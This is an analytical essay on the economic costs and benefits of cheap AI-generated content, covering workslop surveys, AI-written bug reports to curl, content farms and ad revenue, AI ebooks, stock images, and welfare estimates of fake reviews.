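Suppose a grant is worth $10,000 and an application takes ten hours, worth $250. Applying is worthwhile for anyone with more than a 2.5 per cent chance of winning. If AI cuts the work to six minutes, worth $2.50, that threshold falls to 0.025 per cent. Each application also takes an hour of a reviewer's time, worth $25, which applicants have never had to pay for. If the number of applications rises from 100 to 400, the cost of reviewing them rises from $2,500 to $10,000, as much as the grant itself.

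The social cost still falls, from $27,500 to $11,000, because the first 100 applicants spent $25,000 of their own time and the 400 spend only $1,000. Whether society is better off without the filter that effort provided depends on whether reviewers can still pick the right applicant, and on whether they keep reviewing when the cost of their time has quadrupled from $2,500 to $10,000.

The best evidence on picking, which Narayanan ranks first for cover letters, is a study by Cui, Dias and Ye of 5 million letters for more than 100,000 jobs on Freelancer.com. Freelancers who used AI raised their chance of a callback by 3.56 percentage points, or 51 per cent. The correlation between how closely a letter fitted the job and whether its writer got a callback also fell by 51 per cent, and employers turned to work history instead. That probably helps experienced freelancers and hurts newcomers, who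 had little to offer except a careful letter.

Other signals are weakening in the same way. Vincent gives the example of a well-crafted figure early in a scientific paper, which used to make a reviewer a little more confident in the methods. A diligent reviewer shouldn't have relied on it, but it carried some information. The old filter was also unfair. O'Reilly notes that when a scribe took a year to copy a single book, scarcity was an imperfect test of credibility and kept many people from making and reading books. A cover letter in flawless English likewise reflected the applicant's schooling as well as their interest in the job.

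### Workslop

The most quoted estimate of time lost to AI output concerns office work. In September 2025, researchers from Stanford and the coaching company BetterUp described "workslop" in the *Harvard Business Review* as AI-made work that "appears polished but lacks real substance" (quoted in Axios, *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds*, 2025).

The survey covered 1,150 full-time American desk workers. In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 40 per cent had received workslop in the past month, and each incident took 1 hour 56 minutes to deal with. BetterUp valued this at $186 a month for each affected employee, and scaled it up to a company of 10,000 people:

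10,000 × 0.40 × $186 × 12 = $8.9 million a year

BetterUp gives this as $9 million. The $186 is consistent with two incidents a month at about $48 an hour, or one at about $96. The $9 million figure has since been repeated without its conditions. The summary at the top of *Harvard Business Review warns AI 'workslop' is rotting companies from the inside* (Herrera, 2026) puts the cost of low-quality output to companies at "$9M a year in rework" but omits that the estimate is for 10,000 employees.

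Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, is the most useful critic of the survey. The survey's first substantive question was whether people had received work that they believed was AI-generated and that was unhelpful, low quality or lacking in effort, so respondents had to guess which bad work came from AI. The survey did not ask about AI-made work that had helped them. Collins also doubts some of the answers, since about 10 per cent of respondents said that receiving workslop made a colleague seem more capable and trustworthy. His main complaint is that the survey has no counterfactual. He has spent plenty of hours fixing bad work by humans, and people who send AI slop might well have sent bad work without AI.

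Alex Liebscher, a researcher at BetterUp, told the journalist Katie Jacobs that an incident takes "about 20 minutes more than if the sender hadn't used AI", which is about a sixth of the 1 hour 56 minutes spent on each incident. On that basis, AI adds about $1.5 million a year to the 10,000-person company's costs, and the other $7.5 million is the cost of bad work in general. AI would add more if it also makes bad work more frequent, which a comparison between single incidents can't detect.

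Any time AI saves has to be set against these losses. BetterUp and Stanford extended the research to nearly 2,300 workers and leaders in the United States, Canada and Britain between September 2025 and March 2026. BetterUp's *Workslop* reports that 44 per cent of Canadian desk workers had received workslop in the past month and 55 per cent admitted sending it. In a separate survey of leaders, 84 per cent said AI saved them time, on average 6.5 hours a week. That is about 28 hours a month, compared with two hours lost per workslop incident. The estimates of time saved and time lost are self-reported and come from different people. Such estimates can be wrong. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier randomised trial in which software developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster.

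Agarwal and colleagues also report a newer figure, from an anonymous survey at JetBrains, a software tools company. Of 299 respondents, 55 per cent dealt with material they suspected colleagues had made with AI, spending a mean of 1.6 hours a week on it. That is about seven hours a month rather than two. But reading colleagues' work is part of the job, and some of the suspect material was presumably good, so the 1.6 hours are an upper limit on the time wasted.

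In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 187 respondents (18.9 per cent) described AI as shifting work onto the recipient. One complained about colleagues who send AI-made documents with a note asking the reader to check them for accuracy, "as if they're subcontracting the work to ME". Another said they had already asked the AI before asking a colleague, and did not want to be sent the AI's answer.

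The same shift can distort estimates of what AI saves. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which AI speeds up first drafts but some errors get past review and create work later. If a company counts only the time saved on drafts, it overstates its gain. Uneven work also creates queues. For jobs that arrive at random, at a rate of λ per minute, and take a time S, a standard result is

average wait = λ × average of S² ÷ [2 × (1 − λ × average of S)]

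Suppose a reviewer gets one report an hour on average, and each takes exactly 40 minutes to review. A report waits 40 minutes on average before she starts on it. Now suppose the writers use AI, so that four reports in five take her 20 minutes and the fifth, which looks sound but is nonsense, takes 110. Her average time per report has fallen to 38 minutes, but the average wait has risen to 62 minutes, because the reports behind a bad one have to wait until she finishes it.

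A company pays both the sender and the recipient of workslop, so it bears the cost of the wasted time and can act on it, though to the recipient the loss looks like an externality. BetterUp found that blanket orders to use AI were one of the conditions that predict workslop, and managers can withdraw those orders. The case for a tax is therefore much weaker than it is for spam.

### Volunteers who maintain software

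Volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software, which anyone can use and offer to change, and no employer pays for their time. Contributors submit each proposed change as a "pull request", which a maintainer reads before accepting. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries with experience of reviewing code, and 77.8 per cent reported more pull requests to review. Most would not reject a change merely because AI had written it, but they wanted to see what it was for, what tests it had passed and who would look after it later. When this information is missing, the reviewer has more work to do, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt".

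Reviewing AI-generated code seems to take only modestly more work per change. Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The volume of code is the larger problem. A developer quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) describes a teammate's pull requests of one or two thousand lines, which the developer can tell after five minutes' reading are almost entirely AI-written. Some teams refuse to review anything over 500 lines.

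AI can also make a useful message worse. Armin Ronacher, a programmer whom Willison (2026) quotes, describes bug reports from people who saw a real fault but had a model rewrite their account, and the model added wrong guesses about the cause. He would rather have just the command the person ran, what they expected, what happened and the exact error.

The best-documented case of time lost to unwanted content is curl, a program for moving data across the internet that Daniel Stenberg has run for almost thirty years. Curl used to pay a bounty for reports of security flaws, and by 2025 many of the reports described flaws that AI had made up. According to LWN, Stenberg first asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned user could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped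 a little. He ended the bounty in January 2026.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that when curl began taking reports through its old platform again in March, the slop had gone. Almost every report now involved AI. The share that were real vulnerabilities was back to between 15 and 16 per cent, at or above its level before AI, and more of the other reports identified ordinary bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the rate of 2025. By May there was more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, and Stenberg, again quoted by Willison, wrote that he was working more than ever and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours.

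At one report a day, curl's maintainers would learn of about 55 real vulnerabilities a year. They would also have to read about 310 reports that were not vulnerabilities, though some of these would still lead to a repair. Curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to Stenberg (2026), in *curl up 2026 summary*, so the benefit of 55 repairs could be enormous. Everyone who uses curl would benefit, but a few volunteers would do the work. A detector of AI slop would not help them, since the reports are mostly worth reading. They need more people, or money to hire them.

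The defences can also shut out useful contributors. In a study of 294 software projects cited by Rahman and colleagues, the acceptance rate for one-time contributors was an estimated 18 per cent lower than it would have been without the AI surge. Some of those rejected had sent slop, but others were probably beginners with a sound first attempt whom maintainers no longer had time to help.

### Editors, officials and recruiters

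Editors of academic journals can reject a paper without sending it to reviewers. Submissions to *Security Studies*, an international relations journal, rose to two or three times their usual number. In *The Age of Academic Slop is Upon Us*, a former associate editor recalls that many of the papers were about computer science or internet security, and that the journal's rate of immediate rejection rose to 75 per cent. An editor can dismiss a paper on the wrong subject in a minute, so these submissions took much less time per paper than a full review would have.

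Alexander, in *As AI Lowers the Cost of Research*, expects a lot of cheap new research to be sound, and thinks it would be a mistake to treat it like spam. If he is right, a Pigouvian tax that charged authors for the cost of review would reduce submissions of good papers as well as bad ones. People able to judge the work would still be scarce.

Public bodies often have to read what they are sent. American agencies must consider public comments on proposed regulations and respond to the significant ones. Campaigns have long sent thousands of identical letters, which officials can count as one argument. With AI, a campaign can word every letter differently, so officials have to read more of them to discover that they make the same point. But some of the letters will come from people who had something to say and could not have written it without help. Courts face a similar mixture. Schneier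 on Security's *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* describes a flood of AI-generated filings, particularly from people who represent themselves. Counting only the hours judges spend on such filings would miss the benefit to a tenant who answers an eviction notice because a chatbot helped her.

The spam method gives a rough estimate for job applications. An industry report that Narayanan cites, with a warning about its source, counts about 11,000 applications a minute on LinkedIn in July 2025, up more than 45 per cent in a year. That is roughly 4.9 million extra a day. If a recruiter spent 10 seconds on each, at $25 an hour, the extra reading would cost about $125 million a year. The 10 seconds are a guess, and software rejects many applications before anyone sees them. A weak job market would also raise the number of applications, with or without AI. The estimate also leaves out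 the extra effort by applicants, who each send more applications while each one counts for less.

Many institutions have responded by restricting submissions. Sethi, in *Generative AI and the era of increased gatekeeping*, collects examples, including the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, which temporarily stopped taking stories after a rush of AI-made ones, and the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, which now limits scientists to six applications a year. Sethi calls the trend a net loss for society. The NIH limit saves reviewers' time, but it restricts scientists with more than six good ideas as well as those who would send many bad applications.

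## What floods of cheap content do to markets

A journal can reject submissions, but anyone can publish a web page, and advertisers pay when someone opens it. Content farms used this business model with cheap freelancers long before generative AI, which has mainly removed the cost of the writing.

### How a content farm earns money

Most farms rely on *programmatic advertising*, in which software buys and sells advertising spaces one at a time, usually while a page is loading. The money moves like this:

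1. The operator sets up a site with a bland name, such as Times Business News, and has a model write dozens of articles a day, often by rewording other outlets' stories.
2. Readers arrive from search results, social media or Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones.
3. When a reader opens an article, the site offers its advertising spaces for sale, and software acting for advertisers bids on them.
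4. The winner's ad appears. The advertiser pays, the companies that run the auction take a share and the farm keeps the rest.

The software that places ads does little to check what else is on the page. In October 2025 a content farm called News 24 reported that Coca-Cola had threatened to cancel its Super Bowl sponsorship if the rapper Bad Bunny performed, though Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. Ads for Expedia, AT&T and Skechers ran with the story, according to NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues explain in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* that a brand's ads will keep appearing on such sites unless the brand takes steps to exclude those sites.

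A single page earns very little. ANA (2026) reports that advertisers in a benchmark by the Association of National Advertisers, an American trade body, paid about $6.55 to $7.90 per thousand ads in the second quarter of 2026, and that transaction costs took 27.2 per cent of spending. Those averages include streamed television, so a farm's ad spaces probably sell for much less. If they sell for a tenth of the lower price and each page has five, the forty people who clicked on the washing-machine article would see 200 ads, for which advertisers would pay 13 cents. The farm would keep about 9.5 cents, slightly less than the 10 cents it paid for the article. A farm like this depends on publishing many pages and on a few of them becoming popular.

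The advertiser's payment to a content farm is mostly a transfer. Someone who books a flight through an ad beside a false story about Coca-Cola is worth as much to the advertiser as any other customer, and if the ad would otherwise have run in a newspaper, the content farm gains the revenue the newspaper loses.

Farms also earn money by selling links. Search engines treat a link to a site as a kind of recommendation, so businesses that want to rank higher pay for links from sites that look like news. Waugh (2025), in *Journalist says 4,000 fake AI news websites created to game Google algorithms*, describes this trade and the pursuit of Discover traffic, drawing on the work of the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach. Some operators also buy existing news sites for their reputations. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, report that Brown Brothers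 Media, which bought failing news sites and filled them with AI articles, stopped publishing in September, at least temporarily, after an investigation by Futurism.

### Counting the farms

NewsGuard counted 49 AI-written news sites in its first count in 2023 (iTnews, *AI powering clickbait news sites*), 1,121 in November 2024 (O'Connor, 2024, *Watch Out*) and 3,006 in March 2026. In March 2026 it said the total was growing by 300 to 500 a month, a pace that would have taken it past 5,600 by December. But average growth between the last two counts was only about 120 a month. The sites may have started multiplying much faster, or NewsGuard's new detection system, built with the AI-detection company Pangram Labs, may be finding sites that its analysts used to miss.

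Manach's count is far higher. He knew of 70 sites in early 2024 and more than 4,000 by mid-2025, according to News Media Coalition's *Over 4,000 Fake AI News Sites Gaming Google Discover*. By July 2026 he had found more than 15,000 in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages. The definitions differ. NewsGuard includes a site only if it hides its use of AI, looks like the work of human journalists, and there is strong evidence that nobody is editing the output properly. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites Manach found, so a count of businesses would be much smaller.

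None of these figures measures harm, because a site can be counted even if nobody visits it. Advertising spending on such sites is a better guide, and it has fallen. "Made-for-advertising" sites, a category that includes farms with human writers, took 0.39 per cent of benchmark participants' spending in the third quarter of 2025, a record low according to ANA (2025). Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* gives the median as about 15 per cent two years before, though some advertisers were still spending up to 28.7 per cent there. NewsGuard sells advertisers a list of farms to avoid and so gains from a large count, while the ANA gains from showing that its members have dealt with the problem. The benchmark's participants also watch their spending closely, which a small firm that buys ads through Google may not do.

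Some content farms don't need advertising, so a fall in advertising income would not stop them. NewsGuard links 358 of the 3,006 sites it has identified to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that publishes false stories on imitation local newspapers.

View counts measure exposure better than site counts do, but they are also flawed. *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views*, by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), describes 26 channels in English and Russian with AI-written scripts and, in some cases, synthetic newsreaders. They mix real news about the war in Ukraine with invented events, such as the complete destruction of the port at Mykolaiv. The channels had over 1.8 billion lifetime views and nearly 2 million subscribers, but one channel accounted for more than a billion of the views. The oldest account dates from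 2007, and the researchers think someone may have converted the older accounts into content farms in 2025, so some of the views could belong to earlier videos. Ads ran on the videos, but DFRLab could not tell whether the operators received any of the money or YouTube kept it all.

### What publishers lose

A content farm that rewords a newspaper's story can also take the newspaper's readers. The technology site 404 Media found AI copies of other outlets' articles in Google News (*Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles*). Google replied that it doesn't focus on whether a person or an AI wrote an article.

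Publishers' falling income is still poor evidence of what content farms cost them, because AI-written search summaries also take away their visitors. Google now shows these summaries for many searches, and Space Daily (2025) cites Pew Research Center research in which they discouraged people from clicking through to the source. *Google's AI-Generated Search Summaries Harm French Media Traffic and Revenue* (2026), an entry in an OECD database of AI incidents, reports that French media organisations blame the summaries for lost traffic and revenue. A good summary saves readers a click that a farm would waste, but publishers can lose the same amount to either.

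The French case offers a way to separate the effect of content farms on publishers from the effect of Google's summaries. Farms had been spreading in French for about two years before the complaints about the summaries in July 2026. Any losses publishers had before the summaries arrived can't be due to the summaries, and a researcher with traffic records could compare outlets that farms often copy with outlets they seldom copy.

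### Ten million ebooks

Economists have studied books more thoroughly because Amazon shows how many people have rated each one. *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) examines the ten million English-language ebooks that appeared there between 2020 and 2025. About 100,000 new ebooks came out each month until mid-2022, and the monthly total passed 300,000 in late 2025. Travel releases grew ninefold, while education releases did not grow.

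To find out how much of this was AI, they ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen books through Pangram's detector. It flagged almost nothing from before 2023, then 30 per cent of books in 2023, 45 per cent in 2024 and more than 60 per cent at the peak in 2025. They checked the detector by supposing that AI accounted for all the growth since 2022:

implied AI share = (releases this month − average monthly releases in 2022) ÷ releases this month

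NBER's summary of the study, *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market*, reports that releases rose from about 120,000 a month in late 2022 to 300,000 in late 2025. That implies an AI share of at least 60 per cent, close to the detector's estimate.

Few people read most of the AI books. They averaged 5.9 ratings, against 81.9 for the others, though many of the others were older and had had more time to collect ratings. After adjusting for age, category and month of release, Reimers and Waldfogel put the gap at 61 per cent. Much of this gap reflects who uses AI. More than 40 per cent of books by authors who first published after 2022 contained AI text, compared with about 10 per cent for established authors, and the less successful established authors used it more. When the same author published both kinds of book, the AI ones still did worse, but the gap was only 35 to 40 per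 cent as large.

In each category and month, the 200 most-read new books were no better than before AI, judged by how many people read them. Books at lower ranks were better than those at the same ranks before, because the much larger number of releases, though mostly poor, included more decent books. Authors who were already publishing before AI increased their output. Reimers and Waldfogel add in the newest version of *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* that these authors' output of books without AI held steady.

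To put a value on all this, they used a standard model of consumer choice called the nested logit:

consumer surplus ∝ ln[1 + (Σ exp(δⱼ ÷ (1 − σ)))^(1 − σ)]

Here δⱼ is the appeal of book j, which Reimers and Waldfogel infer from its share of readers, and Σ adds up all the books on sale. The parameter σ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much books compete with one another rather than with other activities. When σ is close to 1, a new book takes most of its readers from other books and adds little. Reimers and Waldfogel calculated the surplus from each year's releases with and without the AI books. With σ at 0.443, the AI books raised it by 0.44 per cent in 2023, 3.26 per cent in 2024 and 7.23 per cent in 2025. Other values of σ gave increases of between 3.2 and 9.8 per cent for 2025.

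The paper's first version, in January 2026, suggested that AI could eventually raise the surplus by a quarter to a half, but the newest abstract says only that the gain is modest.

### Why the formula can't find a loss

Suppose two human-written books each have an appeal of 0 and σ is 0.5. The sum inside the brackets is 2, and the surplus is ln(1 + √2), or 0.881. Now add two AI books with an appeal of −1. Each contributes exp(−2), or 0.135, and the surplus rises to 0.919, a gain of about 4 per cent from doubling the number of books. A thousand AI books that almost nobody wants, with an appeal of −10, would add almost nothing, but they could not reduce the surplus, because exp of any number is positive. Reimers and Waldfogel acknowledge in a footnote to their first version that adding any product raises the value of the choice.

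Readers scroll through lists of books, so a thousand worthless ones can hide a good one and take time to sort through. The formula leaves this out because it assumes that a reader sees every book at once and picks the best.

The formula also counts every purchase as a success. Reimers and Waldfogel measure a book's appeal by its number of ratings, so a one-star rating raises it as much as a five-star one. Amazon requires authors to tell it about AI-generated content but doesn't tell buyers. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews that voice this suspicion about technical and trade non-fiction, notes that a book's quality is hard to judge before buying it. If someone pays $8 for a guidebook full of invented hotels, the model counts a gain even though the buyer has lost money.

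Reimers and Waldfogel have evidence against a large loss. The readership and star ratings of human-written books stayed roughly constant through 2025. Their readership should have dropped if AI books had been making them harder to find.

### Dilution

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a gloomier conclusion from sales data in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They took 14,419 self-published novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, ran the full texts through Pangram's detector and matched them to daily sales records from a large publisher. In a fifth of the books, the detector flagged more than 25 per cent of the passages as AI text. These books earned 11.3 per cent of the revenue from launch sales, and their share of all sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 per cent by mid-2026. The top seller took in $643,000 on 80,431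 copies. None of the books disclosed whether it contained AI text.

Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19.2-fold while revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so the average selling title earned less than half as much as before. They call this *dilution*. These multiples are less alarming than they look because they cover only books released since January 2023, so the starting point is a catalogue one quarter old. If authors had released the same number of books every quarter, without AI, the catalogue would still have been 13 times as large after 13 quarters. Revenue per title would also have fallen as the older books stopped selling.

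Chakrabarty and colleagues compared what books earned from pre-orders and their first 90 days on sale. Among books with no AI text, earnings per selling title were lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in seven of eight genres. They rose by 35 per cent in the fantasy, supernatural and horror group, where AI text had arrived last and was least common. This pattern is consistent with AI books diluting the market, though fantasy may just have been in fashion. Dilution does not easily explain why earnings per book rose in 2024, when many AI books were already being published, before falling in 2025. Some successful authors may also have started using AI, which would lower the average for the "no AI text" group even if no human author lost readers.

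Chakrabarty and colleagues say that their comparisons show association rather than cause, and that the net effect on welfare is unclear because readers may gain from variety and lower prices. They wrote with copyright cases in mind, where a human author's lost sales matter even if readers are better off. Those lost sales are mostly a transfer rather than a loss to society, unless readers enjoy the AI books less or good authors stop writing. Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign through 2025 that established authors were stopping.

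The best-selling AI books may also owe part of their success to earlier authors. Among the top 50 books in each group, rare phrases, such as cheeks puffed out "like a demented chipmunk", made up 45.0 per cent of the text of AI-heavy books and 37.7 per cent of the text of books without AI text. A phrase counted as rare if it occurred in at most five published books. The figure for prize-winning and prize-nominated fiction was 19.1 per cent. Chakrabarty and colleagues stress that this overlap doesn't show that a model copied any particular book.

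Dilution is most direct where sellers share a fixed pot of money. Books without AI text had a smaller lead over AI-heavy ones in genres with more titles on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, where readers borrow from a common pool. Music streaming services generally work in a similar way, paying rights holders according to their share of all streams. The French service Deezer reported in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-made tracks a day, roughly a third of all deliveries. These tracks drew only about 0.5 per cent of streams, and up to 70 per cent of those streams were fraudulent, typically bots playing tracks to collect royalties. If undetected, fake plays of these tracks would take at most $3,500 of every $1 million in the pool. As with the cloned-voice scam, most of that would be a transfer, in this case from other rights holders to the fraudsters.

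### Stock images

The market for stock images offers cleaner evidence about cause, because one large platform let AI in through some doors and not others. From December 2022 it accepted AI images in many categories but banned them in others, chiefly for legal reasons to do with brand names. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared the two groups before and after the change. In the categories open to AI:

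| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Active sellers per month | +88% |
| New images per month | +78% |
| Images sold | +39% |
| Variety of images | +28% to +35% |
| Sellers who did not use AI | −23% |

Buyers wanted some of the new images, but supply grew twice as fast as sales, so each image was less likely to sell. Human artists left, and output without AI fell by about 800 images a month. Reimers and Waldfogel did not find this displacement in books, but they list two other studies of images that did find it. In one, illustrators of anime and manga on the Japanese site Pixiv produced less after image generators arrived.

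Goldberg and Lam do not provide a full welfare analysis, and the platform they study differs from Amazon in ways that favour the buyer. Sellers have to label AI images, staff review every submission for technical quality and originality, and all images cost the same. The study's comparison could also overstate how many artists left, if some only moved to categories where AI was banned.

In their theory, which includes search costs, a flood of images can create enough congestion to shrink the whole market. But sales grew on this platform. The clearest hint of congestion was that the quality of images sold improved less in the largest categories than in small ones. In the smallest categories, production shifted almost entirely to AI.

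### When clutter outweighs choice

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, add the missing cost to the buyer's side of the model. A buyer's gain from a purchase is

U = θq − p − β ln(1 + ηD)

where q is the quality of the product, θ is how much this buyer cares about quality, p is the price and D is the amount of AI content on the market. The last term is the cost of clutter. β measures how much clutter bothers people, and η is a scaling constant. Everyone who buys pays this cost, including people who buy only human work. Reimers and Waldfogel's formula in effect sets β to zero.

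Cheaper AI content lowers prices but increases clutter. Suppose that η is 1, that AI content grows from nothing to D = 9, and that lower prices and wider choice are worth $3 to the average buyer. The clutter costs that buyer β × ln(10), or about 2.3β dollars, so buyers gain overall if β is below about 1.3 and lose if it is above. Zhang and Zhang state a general proposition that when β is above a threshold, β*, a fall in the cost of AI content lowers total welfare even though prices also fall. Their proof swaps the signs of the two effects, but the reasoning still holds. In their simulations with high values of β, welfare first rises as AI content spreads and then declines.

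The model shows that a loss is possible, but not that one is occurring in any real market. Zhang and Zhang set β at 2 because that value produces the rise and fall, rather than from measurement. At that value, their baseline simulation still shows a large gain, with total welfare rising from 0.264 to 0.952 and consumer surplus more than quadrupling. Losses appear when they raise β further.

The logarithm is also an assumption, and it affects what one more item costs:

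marginal cost of clutter = βη ÷ (1 + ηD)

With β at 2 and η at 1, an extra unit of AI content costs each buyer 1 when D is 1 and 0.2 when D is 9, so each new piece of junk does less harm than the one before. In the washing-machine example the harm per page rose instead, since an extra page cost searchers $5 when the average page cost $3. Which pattern is right depends on how people search. Someone who reads only the first ten results is no worse off when the number of bad pages after those ten doubles, but someone who checks everything loses more time with every added page.

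### Measuring the clutter

In both pictures, AI has added a huge number of titles, most of them poor. The pictures differ in how much harder each added title makes it to find a good one. Amazon could test this by running an AI detector over its catalogue and hiding the flagged books from a random half of shoppers for six months. It could then compare how long each half searched, how often people left without buying, how many books they returned and how they rated the ones they kept.

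In Reimers and Waldfogel's model, shoppers who see fewer books can never buy more of them. An experiment could test this by using a detector to hide AI-generated books from one group of shoppers. If that group bought more books, or bought as many in less time and liked them better, clutter would be harming shoppers. If it bought fewer and was no happier, the estimated 7 per cent gain would look more believable. The detector would also hide some human-written books by mistake, but if such mistakes were few, they would affect only the size of the result.

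The experiment would not measure the effect on authors, because both groups of shoppers buy from the same authors. To measure that, researchers would have to compare categories flooded with AI-generated books, such as travel, with categories that were not, and track the number, sales and quality of human-written books in each for several years.

Any figure for β would also depend on the platform's filters. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, October 2026) describes sites of unknown origin that posed as local newspapers in key US House races. ChatGPT's answers picked them up, while Google's products avoided promoting them, so the same sites cluttered one service much more than the other. As with spam, a full estimate would have to include what the platform spends on filtering.

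## Decisions made on false information

Like a useless page, a false one wastes the reader's time, but it can also change what the reader does next, which may do far more harm than the loss of 15 seconds. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that cooked rice keeps for two weeks. If he throws the rice away on the third day, as he always does, he loses nothing. If he eats it on the tenth day and falls ill, his loss is the difference between that evening and the one he would have had if he had known the truth.

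The *informed-choice benchmark* turns this comparison into a measure:

harm = value of what the person would have chosen if informed − value of what the person did choose

Both values are those the person would assign if they knew the facts. The measure therefore excludes false beliefs that don't change decisions, however many people hold them, but includes true but misleading stories that do. An odd choice isn't necessarily a mistake, because some people would make the same choice with full information. The measure also excludes harm to other people, such as the illness of the guests who ate the rice, which must be added separately.

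### Fake reviews in an imitation shop

Fake product reviews are the best-measured case, because researchers can find out what an informed shopper would have bought. For *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare*, Akesson, Hahn and colleagues (2023) built an imitation of Amazon where 10,000 people in the UK chose a dash-cam, a pair of headphones or a cordless vacuum cleaner. Each shopper saw five products at the same price and had a chance of receiving the chosen one free. Which?, the British consumer group that funded the study, had rated one of the five a Best Buy, one a Don't Buy and the other three mediocre, but the shoppers didn't see these ratings.

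The researchers put fake reviews on the Don't Buy product for some randomly chosen groups. With honest reviews, about one shopper in ten chose it. Inflated star ratings added 5.8 percentage points and gushing write-ups added about 6 more, so the worst product's share roughly doubled. Fake reviews in which the writer admitted to taking money or reviewed the wrong product worked about as well as polished ones.

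To price these mistakes, the researchers gave 1,000 other people accurate information about the products and used the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure to measure what each product was worth to them. For example, if informed people value the best headphones at $30 and the worst at $10, a shopper whom fake reviews steer from the best pair to the worst loses $20. On average, the stars and write-ups together cost shoppers about 12 cents for each dollar spent. The loss was 13 cents among people who trusted reviews and 8 cents among those who didn't. Frequent online shoppers did worse than occasional ones, so practice doesn't seem to teach people to spot fakes. A warning with tips at the top of the search page cut the loss by 44 per cent.

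About 12 shoppers in 100 moved to the worst product, and the average loss was 12 cents on the dollar, so each of the 12 must have lost value roughly equal to the whole price. That is believable for a vacuum cleaner that barely cleans, but not for one that is slightly worse than its rivals.

### Fake reviews on Amazon itself

*Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) studies Amazon itself, because an imitation shop can't show how sellers respond to each other. Some Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups and refund the price of the product in return for a five-star review. The paper identifies about 1,500 products whose sellers did this and tracks their ratings, sales ranks and prices alongside those of close competitors.

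Their model of ratings starts from a simple formula, which Gandhi and Hollenbeck (2023) set out in an earlier version, *The Welfare Consequences of Fake Reviews*. If a share q of honest buyers would be pleased and a share θ of the reviews is fake, then

share of positive reviews = θ + (1 − θ)q

If 60 per cent of buyers like a kettle, but half of its reviews are fake and positive, 80 per cent will appear to like it. A shopper who knows that fake reviews exist will trust that score less, but she also has to trust the scores of kettles with only genuine reviews less, because she can't tell the two apart. In one survey, people who had read a product's reviews put the chance that its seller had bought some of them at 35.2 per cent when the seller had, and 34.8 per cent when the seller hadn't.

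The researchers combined this with estimates of how sales respond to price and perceived quality, and simulated the same shop without fake reviews. Compared with that simulation, fake reviews raise sales of the products whose sellers buy them by 25.4 per cent and reduce sales of honest sellers' products by 4.1 per cent. Across the sample, the manipulators gain $3.7 million in profit and honest sellers lose $4.3 million, so most of the honest sellers' loss is a transfer to the manipulators.

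Shoppers lose too, but the December 2024 draft gives different figures for how much. The overview gives a net loss of about 24 cents, or 1 per cent of the median price, while the results section gives 15 cents. In the detailed results, shoppers' total welfare falls by 0.68 per cent, or $1.08 million, which works out to 21 cents for each of the 5.1 million items sold. The 15-cent figure is probably an average that includes people who looked but bought nothing.

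The estimate has also changed between versions. In 2023 Gandhi and Hollenbeck put the loss at 0.8 per cent of shoppers' welfare if prices stay fixed, and 0.2 per cent once sellers adjust them. In the December 2024 draft, price adjustment reduces the loss only from 0.78 to 0.68 per cent. The 2025 version of *Misinformation and Mistrust* again concludes that shoppers lose, mainly through worse purchases. UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets* reports slightly larger shifts in sales from the 2025 version, with manipulators gaining 27.2 per cent and honest sellers losing 4.4 per cent. The finding that shoppers lose is solid, but the 24-cent estimate is too uncertain to rely on.

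### Why the two estimates differ

The loss on the real Amazon is about 0.6 cents per dollar spent, a twentieth of the 12 cents in the experiment. Sellers' price changes explain very little of this gap. The experiment fixed every price, whereas on Amazon the price of the typical honest product falls by 6 cents as its seller competes with manipulators, which benefits its buyers. But when Gandhi and colleagues held prices fixed and assumed that shoppers believed every review, which is close to the set-up of the experiment, the loss was still about 0.6 cents.

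Most of the gap comes from how many people switch and how much each of them loses. In the experiment, 12 in 100 shoppers switched to the product with fake reviews, and each lost roughly its whole price. In the simulation, about 4 in 100 switched, and each lost about a sixth of the price. Akesson and colleagues always put the fake reviews on the worst of five products, where they do the most harm, while real products with fake reviews vary in quality. They also asked informed people what a bad product was worth, whereas the Amazon model's estimate is based on sales.

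The Amazon figure better represents an ordinary purchase, while the experiment shows what can happen in a category full of junk. But even the Amazon figure covers only markets that the researchers defined around a product with bought reviews. Multiplying it by all online sales would overstate the harm, so it can't support a worldwide total such as the $227 billion estimate that circulates for fake reviews.

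### Misinformation and mistrust

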